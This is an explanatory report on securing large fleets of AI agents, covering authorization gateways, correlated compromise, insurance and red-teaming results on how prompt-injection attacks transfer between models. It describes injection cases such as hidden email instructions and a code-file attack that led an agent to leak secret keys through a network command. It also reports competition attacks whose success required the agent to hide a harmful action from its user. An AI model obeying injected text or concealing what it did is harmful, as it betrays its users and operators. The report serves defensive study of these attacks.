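# Securing large fleets of AI agents: shared weaknesses, correlated compromise and population-wide defence

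## What per-agent security checks, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and update records. Agents need access to real accounts to do this work, and an attacker who takes control of an agent gains the same access. Most security work examines agents one at a time, checking who each agent is (authentication) and what it may do (authorization). Such checks make up per-agent security.

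But agents seldom run alone. A fleet is a large set of deployed agents that one operator runs or one provider serves. Many companies build their fleets on the same few models and programs. Fleets that share models, software or services form an ecosystem. Because of this sharing, one flaw or stolen key can affect thousands of agents, even if each one passes its own security checks.

### The parts of an agent

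An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that predicts what text should follow its input. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The software around it, called the agent framework, gives it tools, memory and permissions.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, traced how open-source frameworks handle a request. When an event arrives, such as a message or a scheduled trigger, the framework combines it with the agent's standing instructions, relevant notes from memory and descriptions of the available tools, and passes all of it to the model as text. The model replies with text that may contain a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. The framework runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop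 continues until the model signals that the task is done or the framework reaches its limit on steps.

Tools that reach an outside service need a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives its holder access. An agent's memory carries notes from one task into later ones, so anything harmful that gets in can come back days later. Users can also install add-ons, either new tools or "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a job and sometimes include programs.

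### One email and one customer record

A customer writes to a sales office that her firm has moved, and the office's AI agent has to enter the new address in the customer database. This is ordinary work for such products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Eight of the 13 built for business workflows act through connectors to customer databases, and six of the 30 can start work on a trigger such as a new email and run with no person involved.

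Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether policy allows it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate the two because they fail differently. An agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for the action it requests.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a design that applies both checks to every tool call. The agent's tool calls must go through a gateway on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to work through the morning's customer mail.

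1. The clerk's software signs the message with a secret key. The signature covers the clerk's user name, the session, a digital fingerprint of the text, a random number for one use only, and the time.
2. The gateway checks the signature, rejects the message if its time is more than 300 seconds off, and rejects it if the random number has appeared before. An attacker who recorded the message therefore cannot replay it. The gateway then ties the session to the clerk.
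3. The agent reads the customer's email and produces a tool call that would change the address. The framework sends this call to the gateway along with the identifier of the clerk's message.
4. The gateway looks up the policy. It checks whether the clerk's role may use the database tool, whether the arguments stay within set limits (which files, web addresses or recipients, and how much data), and whether the tool has run too often.
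5. It allows or refuses the call and logs the decision. Each log entry incorporates a fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering breaks the chain. The gateway can also hold the database password itself and add it only after approval.

The customer's email has no signature, so nothing in it can change whose authority the agent is using. This helps against impostors. Kodathala rebuilt nine cases from a published study of misbehaving agents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not who was asking blocked four. In the five it missed, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs.

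In another of Kodathala's results, the gateway stopped every attack from reaching a tool across eight scenarios. Without it, the models that completed the whole test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive of the 15 models refused only half. But the gateway was certain to refuse, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the requester's role in the test excluded the dangerous tools. The result still shows that the gateway protected weak and strong models equally.

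### Prompt injection

Suppose the customer's email also contains a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the agent to change another customer's payment details. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never treat one as the other. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix is unavailable for language models because a model receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next piece of it. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight.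 Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but neither creates a boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. The four frameworks that Pirch and colleagues tested all feed trusted and untrusted text to the model together.

The gateway allows the injected call because the clerk's signature is genuine, the session is the clerk's, the role permits database updates, and a single update breaks no limit. The attacker has got a program with legitimate authority to use that authority on the attacker's behalf, without stealing an identity. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. Kodathala acknowledges that an injection acting under the user's own authority is checked only against that user's argument and rate rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's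 *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national security agencies, warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

Tighter rules can catch some of these calls, but they can also block legitimate ones. In a test on simulated banking tasks, Kodathala restricted payments to known payees. The rule blocked all seven attacker-directed calls that two models made. It also blocked an honest first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The sales office would face the same trade-off, since a rule against changing records based on an email would forbid the agent's job.

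*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general case for putting enforcement outside the model. It proposes treating the model as an operating system treats any program, as something that may misbehave for whatever reason. A separate component checks each action against an explicit policy before it happens. The agent gets only the permissions its task needs (least privilege), no action can bypass the check (complete mediation), and secrets may not flow to untrusted places, even through allowed actions (secure information flow).

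The paper applies these principles to eleven real attacks. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to `ping`, a network command. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. Running it triggered a lookup of a domain name containing the keys, which sent them to the attacker's server. Narrower permissions, or a rule on where secrets may travel, would have stopped the leak even if the model followed the hidden instruction.

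Critics reply that a capable enough agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. The paper answers that known escapes went through incomplete checks. That is fair, but nobody has built a complete set of checks for a general-purpose agent. A more immediate problem is that someone has to write the policy. The clerk's request was a sentence in ordinary English, and the paper leaves open how to turn such sentences into precise rules that provably mean the same thing.

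### Ten thousand copies

The office agent might run as 10,000 copies, some in one large company and the rest in many smaller ones. Each copy has its own identity and sits behind a gateway, but the copies still have a good deal in common.

- The model. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine let the customer choose among providers, which spreads the dependence a little, but an injection that works on one copy of a model has a good chance against the next copy.
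- The framework. A bug in how it stores memory or checks file access is present in every installation of the same version. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, is the best-known case.
- Add-ons. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, so one add-on can serve many different products. Kodathala cites an email add-on, postmark-mcp, that went through 15 clean releases before its publisher added code to steal mail.
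- Credentials. Copies may use the same key, or depend on one master credential that obtains access for all of them.
- Services. Every copy calls some model provider, identity service, database host and source of software updates, and often the same ones.
- The content they read. An attacker can send one email to 10,000 inboxes, or plant one instruction on a web page that every copy consults.

Sharing credentials can be a deliberate and sensible design. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity service for agents, each agent has its own identity but no credential. A template called a blueprint holds the credential for every agent made from it. According to Microsoft's *Agent identity*, when an agent calls a tool, the hosting service presents the blueprint's credential and receives a token for that one agent. It exchanges this for a token valid at a single destination, which then checks the agent's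 role. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) confirmed by hands-on testing that a credential can be set only on the blueprint.

A thief who copied that credential could presumably obtain tokens in the name of any agent under the blueprint. Microsoft recommends that production blueprints store no secret, which removes the easiest theft, but the agents still all depend on the same blueprint. Administrators can grant a permission once and have every agent under the blueprint inherit it. The shared dependence also helps defenders. According to Microsoft, disabling the blueprint prevents all of its agents from authenticating.

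### Three questions about the whole population

A check on a single agent, however good, does not show how many of the 10,000 agents would fail together, whether a failure can pass from one copy to another, or who could see it happening or stop it.

Suppose testers find that one hostile email in a hundred fools a copy of the agent. This could mean that each such email fools about 100 of the 10,000 copies, or that ninety-nine emails fool none of them and the hundredth fools them all. Testing one copy, however extensively, can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure the correlation between copies.

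Per-agent checks also miss attacks that spread between agents, because each gateway checks only one permitted action at a time. For example, a fooled copy can write the attacker's text into a customer record, and a second copy can read that record the next day. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, argue that local checks miss such failures because the harm arises as information passes from one agent to another. Their review covers agents whose outputs affect each other, but the same email could also compromise many copies that never communicate. Cutting the links between agents would therefore stop the spread without fixing the weakness they share.

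Each office's log would contain one odd but permitted update. Only someone with many offices' logs could notice that thousands of agents had made the same update within an hour, and Yang and colleagues point out that such an observer has to hold a lot of sensitive data and becomes a target too. Current products vary in how well they let users monitor and stop agents. Twelve of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, and four that act autonomously document none. Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once.

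Who can act depends heavily on whether the agents form a fleet or an ecosystem. The large company can pool its own logs, disable a blueprint and order an update, but no one has those powers over all 10,000 agents in the ecosystem. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze, for example, to build agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee how each customer will use the agents, and that the customer cannot inspect the model. Official work has started with the easier case, agents inside a single enterprise. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a project for the US standards institute NIST on identifying these agents, authorizing them and logging their actions, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Even the per-agent work is unfinished. *AI Identity*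 (2026) found that a draft internet standard for agent identity still had "TODO Security" where its security analysis belongs.

### What the single-agent checks contribute

Per-agent controls still matter because they limit the damage from a shared failure. Suppose one email fools all 10,000 copies of an agent. The result is a large clean-up if each copy can edit only the records of its own office's customers, but 10,000 thefts if each can export the whole database. The controls shrink the blast radius, which is the set of agents, accounts and data that one compromise can reach. They do this whatever made the agent go wrong, so they help even when the cause is a flaw nobody has found yet.

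Fleet-level measures also depend on per-agent controls. To cut off compromised agents without affecting the others, an operator must be able to revoke each agent's identity separately. Comparing agents' behaviour requires logs that record which agent did what. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, all of a project's unpublished agents share one identity, which Microsoft tells customers to treat as "a broader blast radius". An investigator who finds a malicious action under that identity cannot tell from the identity alone which agent was responsible, and revoking its access cuts off every unpublished agent in the project.

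## How sharing a weakness changes the size of a loss

An operator can estimate long-run losses from the average rate at which attackers compromise agents, but can't tell much from it about how bad a single year can get. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, each with a 0.5% chance of compromise in a given year, the expected loss is 50 agents a year, whatever the agents have in common.

If the agents fail independently, the number of losses will be close to the average in almost every year. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically are from the average, is about 7. More than 75 losses would occur in less than one year in a thousand.

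If the agents are instead always compromised together, perhaps because they depend on one master key, the average loss is still 50 agents a year. But the operator loses nothing in 99.5% of years and all 10,000 agents in the other 0.5%. This fleet has a 95% chance of going ten years without a loss, so a clean record is poor evidence of safety.

### From pairs of agents to the whole fleet

Most fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two agents, written r, measures how strongly the compromise of one is linked to the compromise of the other. At r = 0 the two compromises are independent, and at r = 1 either both agents are compromised or neither is. If each agent has a chance p of compromise and one has already been compromised, the chance that the other has been too is p + r(1 − p). With p at 0.5% and r at 0.1, that is about 10%, or roughly twenty times p.

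To get the spread for a fleet of N agents, count each agent as 1 if an attacker compromises it during the year and as 0 otherwise. The year's losses are the sum of these counts. The variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

- Each agent contributes p(1 − p), which makes Np(1 − p) in all.
- Each agent also shares a covariance of rp(1 − p) with every other agent. There are N(N − 1) such pairings, counting each pair in both directions.

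Adding the parts gives

variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

For the fleet of 10,000 with r = 0.1, the variance is 49.75 × 1,000.9, or about 49,800, and the standard deviation is about 223. The second part of the variance grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, so in a large fleet it is much larger than the first part even when r is small.

The same formula gives an effective number of independent agents. If n agents fail independently, the fraction lost has variance p(1 − p)/n. For the correlated fleet, the variance of that fraction is p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The two are equal when

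n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

At r = 0.1, n is about 10, so the fraction of this fleet lost in a year is as unpredictable as it would be for ten unrelated agents. Growing the fleet to a million agents would not help, because n cannot exceed 1/r however large N gets.

| Correlation r | Expected losses | Standard deviation | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 23 | 909 |
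| 0.01 | 50 | 71 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 223 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 705 | 1 |

I would expect an operator that tested agents in pairs to miss the correlation in the second row. At r = 0.001, the compromise of one agent raises another's chance of compromise only from 0.5% to 0.6%, yet the standard deviation for the fleet more than triples.

### What the correlation leaves out

Two fleets can have the same average loss and the same r but very different worst cases. Suppose one operator divides its 10,000 agents equally among ten frameworks. Each framework has a 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw that takes down its whole group, and the frameworks fail independently. The average r over all pairs of agents is about 0.1. The operator loses a group of 1,000 about one year in twenty, and the chance of losing all ten in one year is negligible.

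A second operator runs everything on one framework. Each year, every agent has its own 0.45% chance of compromise, and there is also a 0.05% chance that a framework flaw compromises the whole fleet. As before, expected losses are 50 agents, r is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 223. But this operator loses about 45 agents in an ordinary year and all 10,000 about once in 2,000 years. An operator that could survive losing 1,000 agents but not 10,000 should care a great deal which fleet it has, but it can't find out from r.

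The single-framework fleet is exposed to what reliability engineers call common-cause failure. A plant may install two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a flood that reaches both can disable them together. Engineers often split each part's chance of failure into a share from causes that affect only that part and a share from causes that affect every part at once. In the single-framework fleet, the common cause accounts for about a tenth of each agent's risk, which is why r is near 0.1.

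A shared weakness also undermines the use of agents to check each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system for detecting bank fraud with five agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. If each agent missed 10% of schemes, all five would miss one scheme in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but one in ten if their blind spots were identical.

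Incident logs are a poor guide to this kind of risk. In all but one year in 2,000, the single-framework fleet's losses look like those of independent agents, and an analyst who estimated r from them would get a value close to zero. A better guide is a list of the components agents share, with an estimate of what each could bring down. Experiments on how often one attack works on several models can help with these estimates.

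The arithmetic also treats p as fixed, but p depends on how many others use the same component, because attackers choose their targets. If an attack costs $200,000 to develop and each compromised agent is worth $100, a component with 1,000 users yields only $100,000 and is not worth attacking, while one with 10,000 users yields $1 million. Attackers can also accumulate access and use it everywhere on the same day.

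The cost of developing attacks changes too. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, produced working attacks on a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, compared with twice for the company's previous leading model. If the cost of the $200,000 attack fell to $50,000, the component with 1,000 users would become a target as well. A rate calculated from last year's incidents can't reflect such a drop.

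### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Insurers make money by pooling risks that seldom cause losses at the same time. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, pointed out that computer failures can be correlated both within a firm and across firms. A malicious employee may damage many systems inside one firm without affecting others, so the correlation is high within the firm and low across firms. Worms such as Blaster and Sasser, which exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows, infected computers at firms all over the world.

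Correlation within a firm makes the firm's losses more erratic, which affects whether it wants insurance, while correlation across firms affects what the insurer has to charge. For agents, a stolen key to one company's fleet resembles the malicious employee, and a flaw in a popular model or framework resembles the worm.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies with ten agents each. Each company has a 0.5% yearly chance of having all its agents compromised together, which costs $1 million. If the companies' risks are independent, the insurer expects five claims a year and will see thirteen or more only about once in 500 years. If all the companies are always compromised together, expected claims are still $5 million a year, but the insurer has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $1 billion. It has to keep roughly that much capital available. If investors want a 5% return on it, the capital costs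 $50 million a year, ten times the expected claims.

Insurers of buildings can spread their risk by covering several regions, since one hurricane will not hit both Florida and Japan. CyberCube's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* warns that cyber insurers can less easily spread their risk this way. The company, which sells risk models to insurers, estimates that cyber premiums worldwide exceed $16 billion a year and that the most insurers could owe under their policies is close to $3 trillion. An event that made them pay 1% of that maximum would cost about $30 billion, almost two years of premiums.

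Currat and colleagues use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one event produces claims from many policyholders. Insurers respond by capping their total exposure, setting lower limits for particular kinds of loss (sub-limits), excluding some losses and requiring customers to bear part of the loss. Because past data contain few disasters, insurers also simulate scenarios such as a long cloud outage. The main catastrophe models come from three vendors and can give different results for the same set of policies. Currat and colleagues put the insured share of global economic losses from cyber incidents at only about 1%.

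### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, about 85% of the insured losses came through property policies, according to Currat and colleagues. The losses surprised insurers because these policies neither included nor excluded computer attacks. The industry called this "silent cyber", and now worries about "silent AI". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re thinks dependence on a few model providers makes large, correlated losses of this kind more likely.

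In late 2025 the American insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked regulators for permission to exclude AI systems, including agents, from general business policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not an upstream failure that caused many such losses at once.

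In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. By August more insurers were filing to use the exclusions, a lawyer told Jergler (2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

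Cyber policies, which matter more for hijacked agents, changed less. Currat and colleagues found in June 2026 that most did not exclude AI risks, and the reinsurer Munich Re saw no need for broad exclusions. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that insurers were mostly clarifying their wording. But some were discussing exclusions for cases where a single model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb had already agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could cause widespread ones. Such exclusions target correlated losses, so an operator may be covered when only its own agents fail but not when agents at many organisations fail together.

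QBE used a sub-limit instead. Life Insurance International reported that a QBE cyber policy worth up to $5 million pays only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language models to use them without paying.

Even without an exclusion, a cyber policy may not cover losses caused by an agent. Most policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, and Claims Journal points out that an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. Prompt injection could also lead to disputes over coverage, because the hijacked agent uses valid credentials even though an attacker controls it.

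Another dispute is over whether losses from a systemic AI fault count as one claim or many. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing about professional liability insurance, note that they could count as either. Suppose a fault costs 1,000 clients $50,000 each, and the policy has a $5 million limit and a $100,000 deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. If the $50 million loss is a single claim, the insurer pays the full $5 million limit, but if it is 1,000 claims, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

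Brokers and policy specialists have objected to sweeping exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to promote better risk management instead. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, but the objection has some force, because an insurer that excludes AI altogether gives up its chance to influence how customers use it.

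### The risk an operator adds for others

An operator choosing a model or framework will compare price, quality and its own risk, but it has little reason to consider the risk its choice creates for everyone else using the same component. Economists call such an effect on people outside the decision an externality.

Suppose 100 operators use a component that has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked each year, and a successful attack costs every user $1 million. Each additional user makes the component a slightly better target, raising the yearly chance by 0.01 percentage points. When another operator joins, its own expected loss is $10,100 a year. It also adds $100 a year to the expected loss of each of the other 100 operators, or $10,000 in total.

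Now suppose a rarer component, which attackers ignore, costs $15,000 a year more to run. Choosing the popular one saves the newcomer $4,900 but leaves all the operators together $5,100 worse off. The choice is still sensible for the newcomer, as it was for every operator that joined before it.

The size of this effect depends on the assumption that each new user attracts more attacks. The most popular models may already be such attractive targets that one more user doesn't change the odds of an attack. Another user would still make a simultaneous failure larger, and victims might wait longer for help from the same specialists. However, popular components may also receive more scrutiny and faster repairs, which benefit every user and should be counted when assessing the case for diversity.

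Insurers could, in principle, charge operators for some of the risk they add. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would encourage good practice by basing premiums on each customer's level of self-protection. But an operator with excellent defences can still add to a dangerous concentration of customers using the same component. To charge for that, insurers would have to base each customer's premium on how many of their other customers use that component.

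An insurer that covers both a service provider and the provider's customers has a stronger reason to limit breaches that spread between them, because it pays for the resulting losses. Khalili, Liu and Romanosky, in *Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting*, argue that such an insurer can control this spill-over and lower the total risk across its policyholders. For agents, the insurer might offer a discount to a model provider or framework developer that improves its security, and recover the money through fewer claims from companies downstream. A blanket exclusion creates no such incentive. Form CG 40 47 treats generative AI as a single category, so an operator gets no more cover by choosing a rarer model.

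## How often one attack works on many models

Most agents run on one of a few families of AI models. An attack on one family endangers agents built on another only if it transfers, meaning that it also works on models it was not made for. If attacks never transferred, an attacker would have to develop a new attack for every model, and a flaw in one model would affect only the agents that run on it. Much of the evidence comes from public competitions, where attacks do transfer, but much better in one direction than in the other.

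### An open competition against 13 models

In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a three-week competition it had organised with several AI developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. Participants wrote part of something the agent would read during the job, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. In most scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then concealed it from the user in its reply.

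The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

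A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. On a different Gray Swan test with stronger attacks, prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The competition gave attackers advantages they would rarely have in practice. They could read the agent's whole conversation, and they knew the exact action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, the rules prevented participants from adapting an attack over several exchanges with the agent, which might have produced more successes.

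### From strong models to weak ones

To measure transfer, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine from each pair of model and scenario. They reran each one in the same scenario on all 13 models and two others. The table gives the main results.

| Attacks that had beaten | Attacks selected | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
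| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, did not work on Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, points out the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

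Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits something basic in how language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. Attacks may differ only in strength, and models only in resistance, so an attack that beats the most resistant model will usually beat the rest. Either way, adding less resistant models to a fleet does little to contain an attack that can beat its most resistant one.

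The 44–81% range rests on only 44 attacks from at most 13 scenarios. It may also be too high because participants could reuse attacks, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge. Someone whose attack had already worked on five models might try it on Opus 4.5. If it succeeded, it could enter the test as an "Opus attack" that was already known to transfer.

An attack doesn't always work twice even on the same model, partly because models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one attack may compromise only some of a model's copies. Suppose 10,000 agents do the same job and read the same email, half of them running on Opus 4.5 and half on another model in the test. If an attack that once beat Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of working there again, it would compromise an average of 2,500 agents in the first group and between 2,200 and 4,050 in the second. An attack developed on Qwen3 VL would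 compromise almost none of the Opus group.

These transfer rates are averages over many attacks, and a single rerun per model can't show how far the copies would fail together. An operator also can't use the rates directly as the correlation r in the formula for a fleet's losses, because they cover only attacks that have already beaten one model, while r also depends on how often such attacks turn up.

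### One template for many jobs

The reruns kept each attack in its original scenario. Real agents do many different jobs, so an attacker would also want text that works in other scenarios with only a few words changed. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording and found five groups that each spanned at least three scenarios.

The largest group contained 63 attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Those scenarios and models can be paired in 189 ways, so 63 successes don't show that the template would work in every pairing. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks, and three of the other groups also came from one participant each, so it doesn't take a large team to threaten several model families at once.

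The exact wording of an attack seems to matter more than its general idea. The researchers sorted all attempts into 27 broad tactics, whose success rates ranged only from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Attempts that used a simulation, game or fiction had an unremarkable success rate of 3.7%. A defender who knows that attackers often use simulations therefore knows little about which ones will work.

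### The 2025 competition and the later rounds of 2026

Results from an earlier, larger Gray Swan competition had suggested the same. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. Gray Swan reports that success rates ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% across models. These rates are not comparable with the 2026 rates, because the 2025 participants could also attack an agent directly by posing as its user.

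Attacks on the more robust models transferred best in 2025 too. Models from the same developer, such as two versions of Claude or two of GPT, also had similar weaknesses. An operator that divides its agents between such models therefore probably gains less protection than one that uses models from different developers. One template broke between 45% and 58% of the tested behaviours on three versions of Gemini, and 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks transferred between models.

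Gray Swan now repeats the 2026 competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an American developer of open models, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. According to TechFeed, the first-quarter round supplied a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic used this benchmark in July 2026 to compare its new Claude Opus 5 with other models. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Anthropic flags as not comparable, none of the models was used to produce the attacks, so their results measure transfer to newer models.

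An attacker given 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in 5.5%. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for Luna, the weakest GPT-5.6 variant. Anthropic was comparing its own models with competitors', but the attacks came from outside the company, which makes the comparison more credible. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

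A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, the second figure would be about 38%. Successes must therefore be concentrated in certain attacks or scenarios. For a fleet built on one model, this suggests that successful emails will be rare but able to fool many copies at once.

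Good results against a fixed set of attacks are weaker evidence about new ones, as Anthropic cautions. On the benchmark, only 2.6% of attackers given 15 tries succeeded against its Mythos 5 model. In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, attacks by professional testers succeeded against the same model in 29.7% of attempts. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios once Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which inspect what the model reads and block suspicious actions. But those safeguards cover many agents, so a way around them would also be a shared weakness.

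Reflection's tests of open models show that an attack can stop working on some models while remaining effective on others. The company planted the same fixed message, which impersonates the user, in material that 11 models read while working. In one set of tasks, the attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, and it succeeded at most 3.1% of the time against each of six others, including Reflection's own Beam. It still succeeded 17.9% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash, 32.5% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. A short standing instruction to ignore commands found in such material cut the rate for Inkling 1T to 1.1%.

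An attacker that adapts is harder to stop. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against Claude models, then tested it on Beam with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. Training against one company's models had evidently taught the attacker skills that also worked against another's.

### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Transfer rates describe models two at a time, so they don't show how many different attacks it would take to compromise most of an ecosystem. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a measure of this called systemic adversarial robustness. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low score means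 that the models share their weaknesses.

Suppose there are five models, A to E, and the target is to break 80% of them, or four models. In one pool, the first attack breaks A and B, the second breaks C and D, and the third breaks E. No attack breaks more than two models, so reaching the target takes two attacks, and the score is 2/5 = 0.4. In another pool, one attack breaks A, B, C and D, and a different one breaks E. One attack is enough to reach the target, so the score is 1/5 = 0.2.

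Testing each model separately would not distinguish these pools, since every model in both has a weakness. The scores also depend on the target, and rise to 0.6 and 0.4 if the attacks must succeed on all five models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore calculate the score for a range of targets, and set it to 1 if no collection of attacks can reach the target.

Finding the smallest collection exactly is impractical for large pools, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast. The researchers estimate it with a greedy procedure, which takes the best-looking step each time without planning ahead:

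1. Search for one attack that breaks as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. Keep the attack and remove the models it broke.
3. Repeat with the models that are left until enough have fallen.

If the search in step 1 finds no attack that breaks any of the models, the procedure searches for an attack on a single model, and drops that model if this search also fails.

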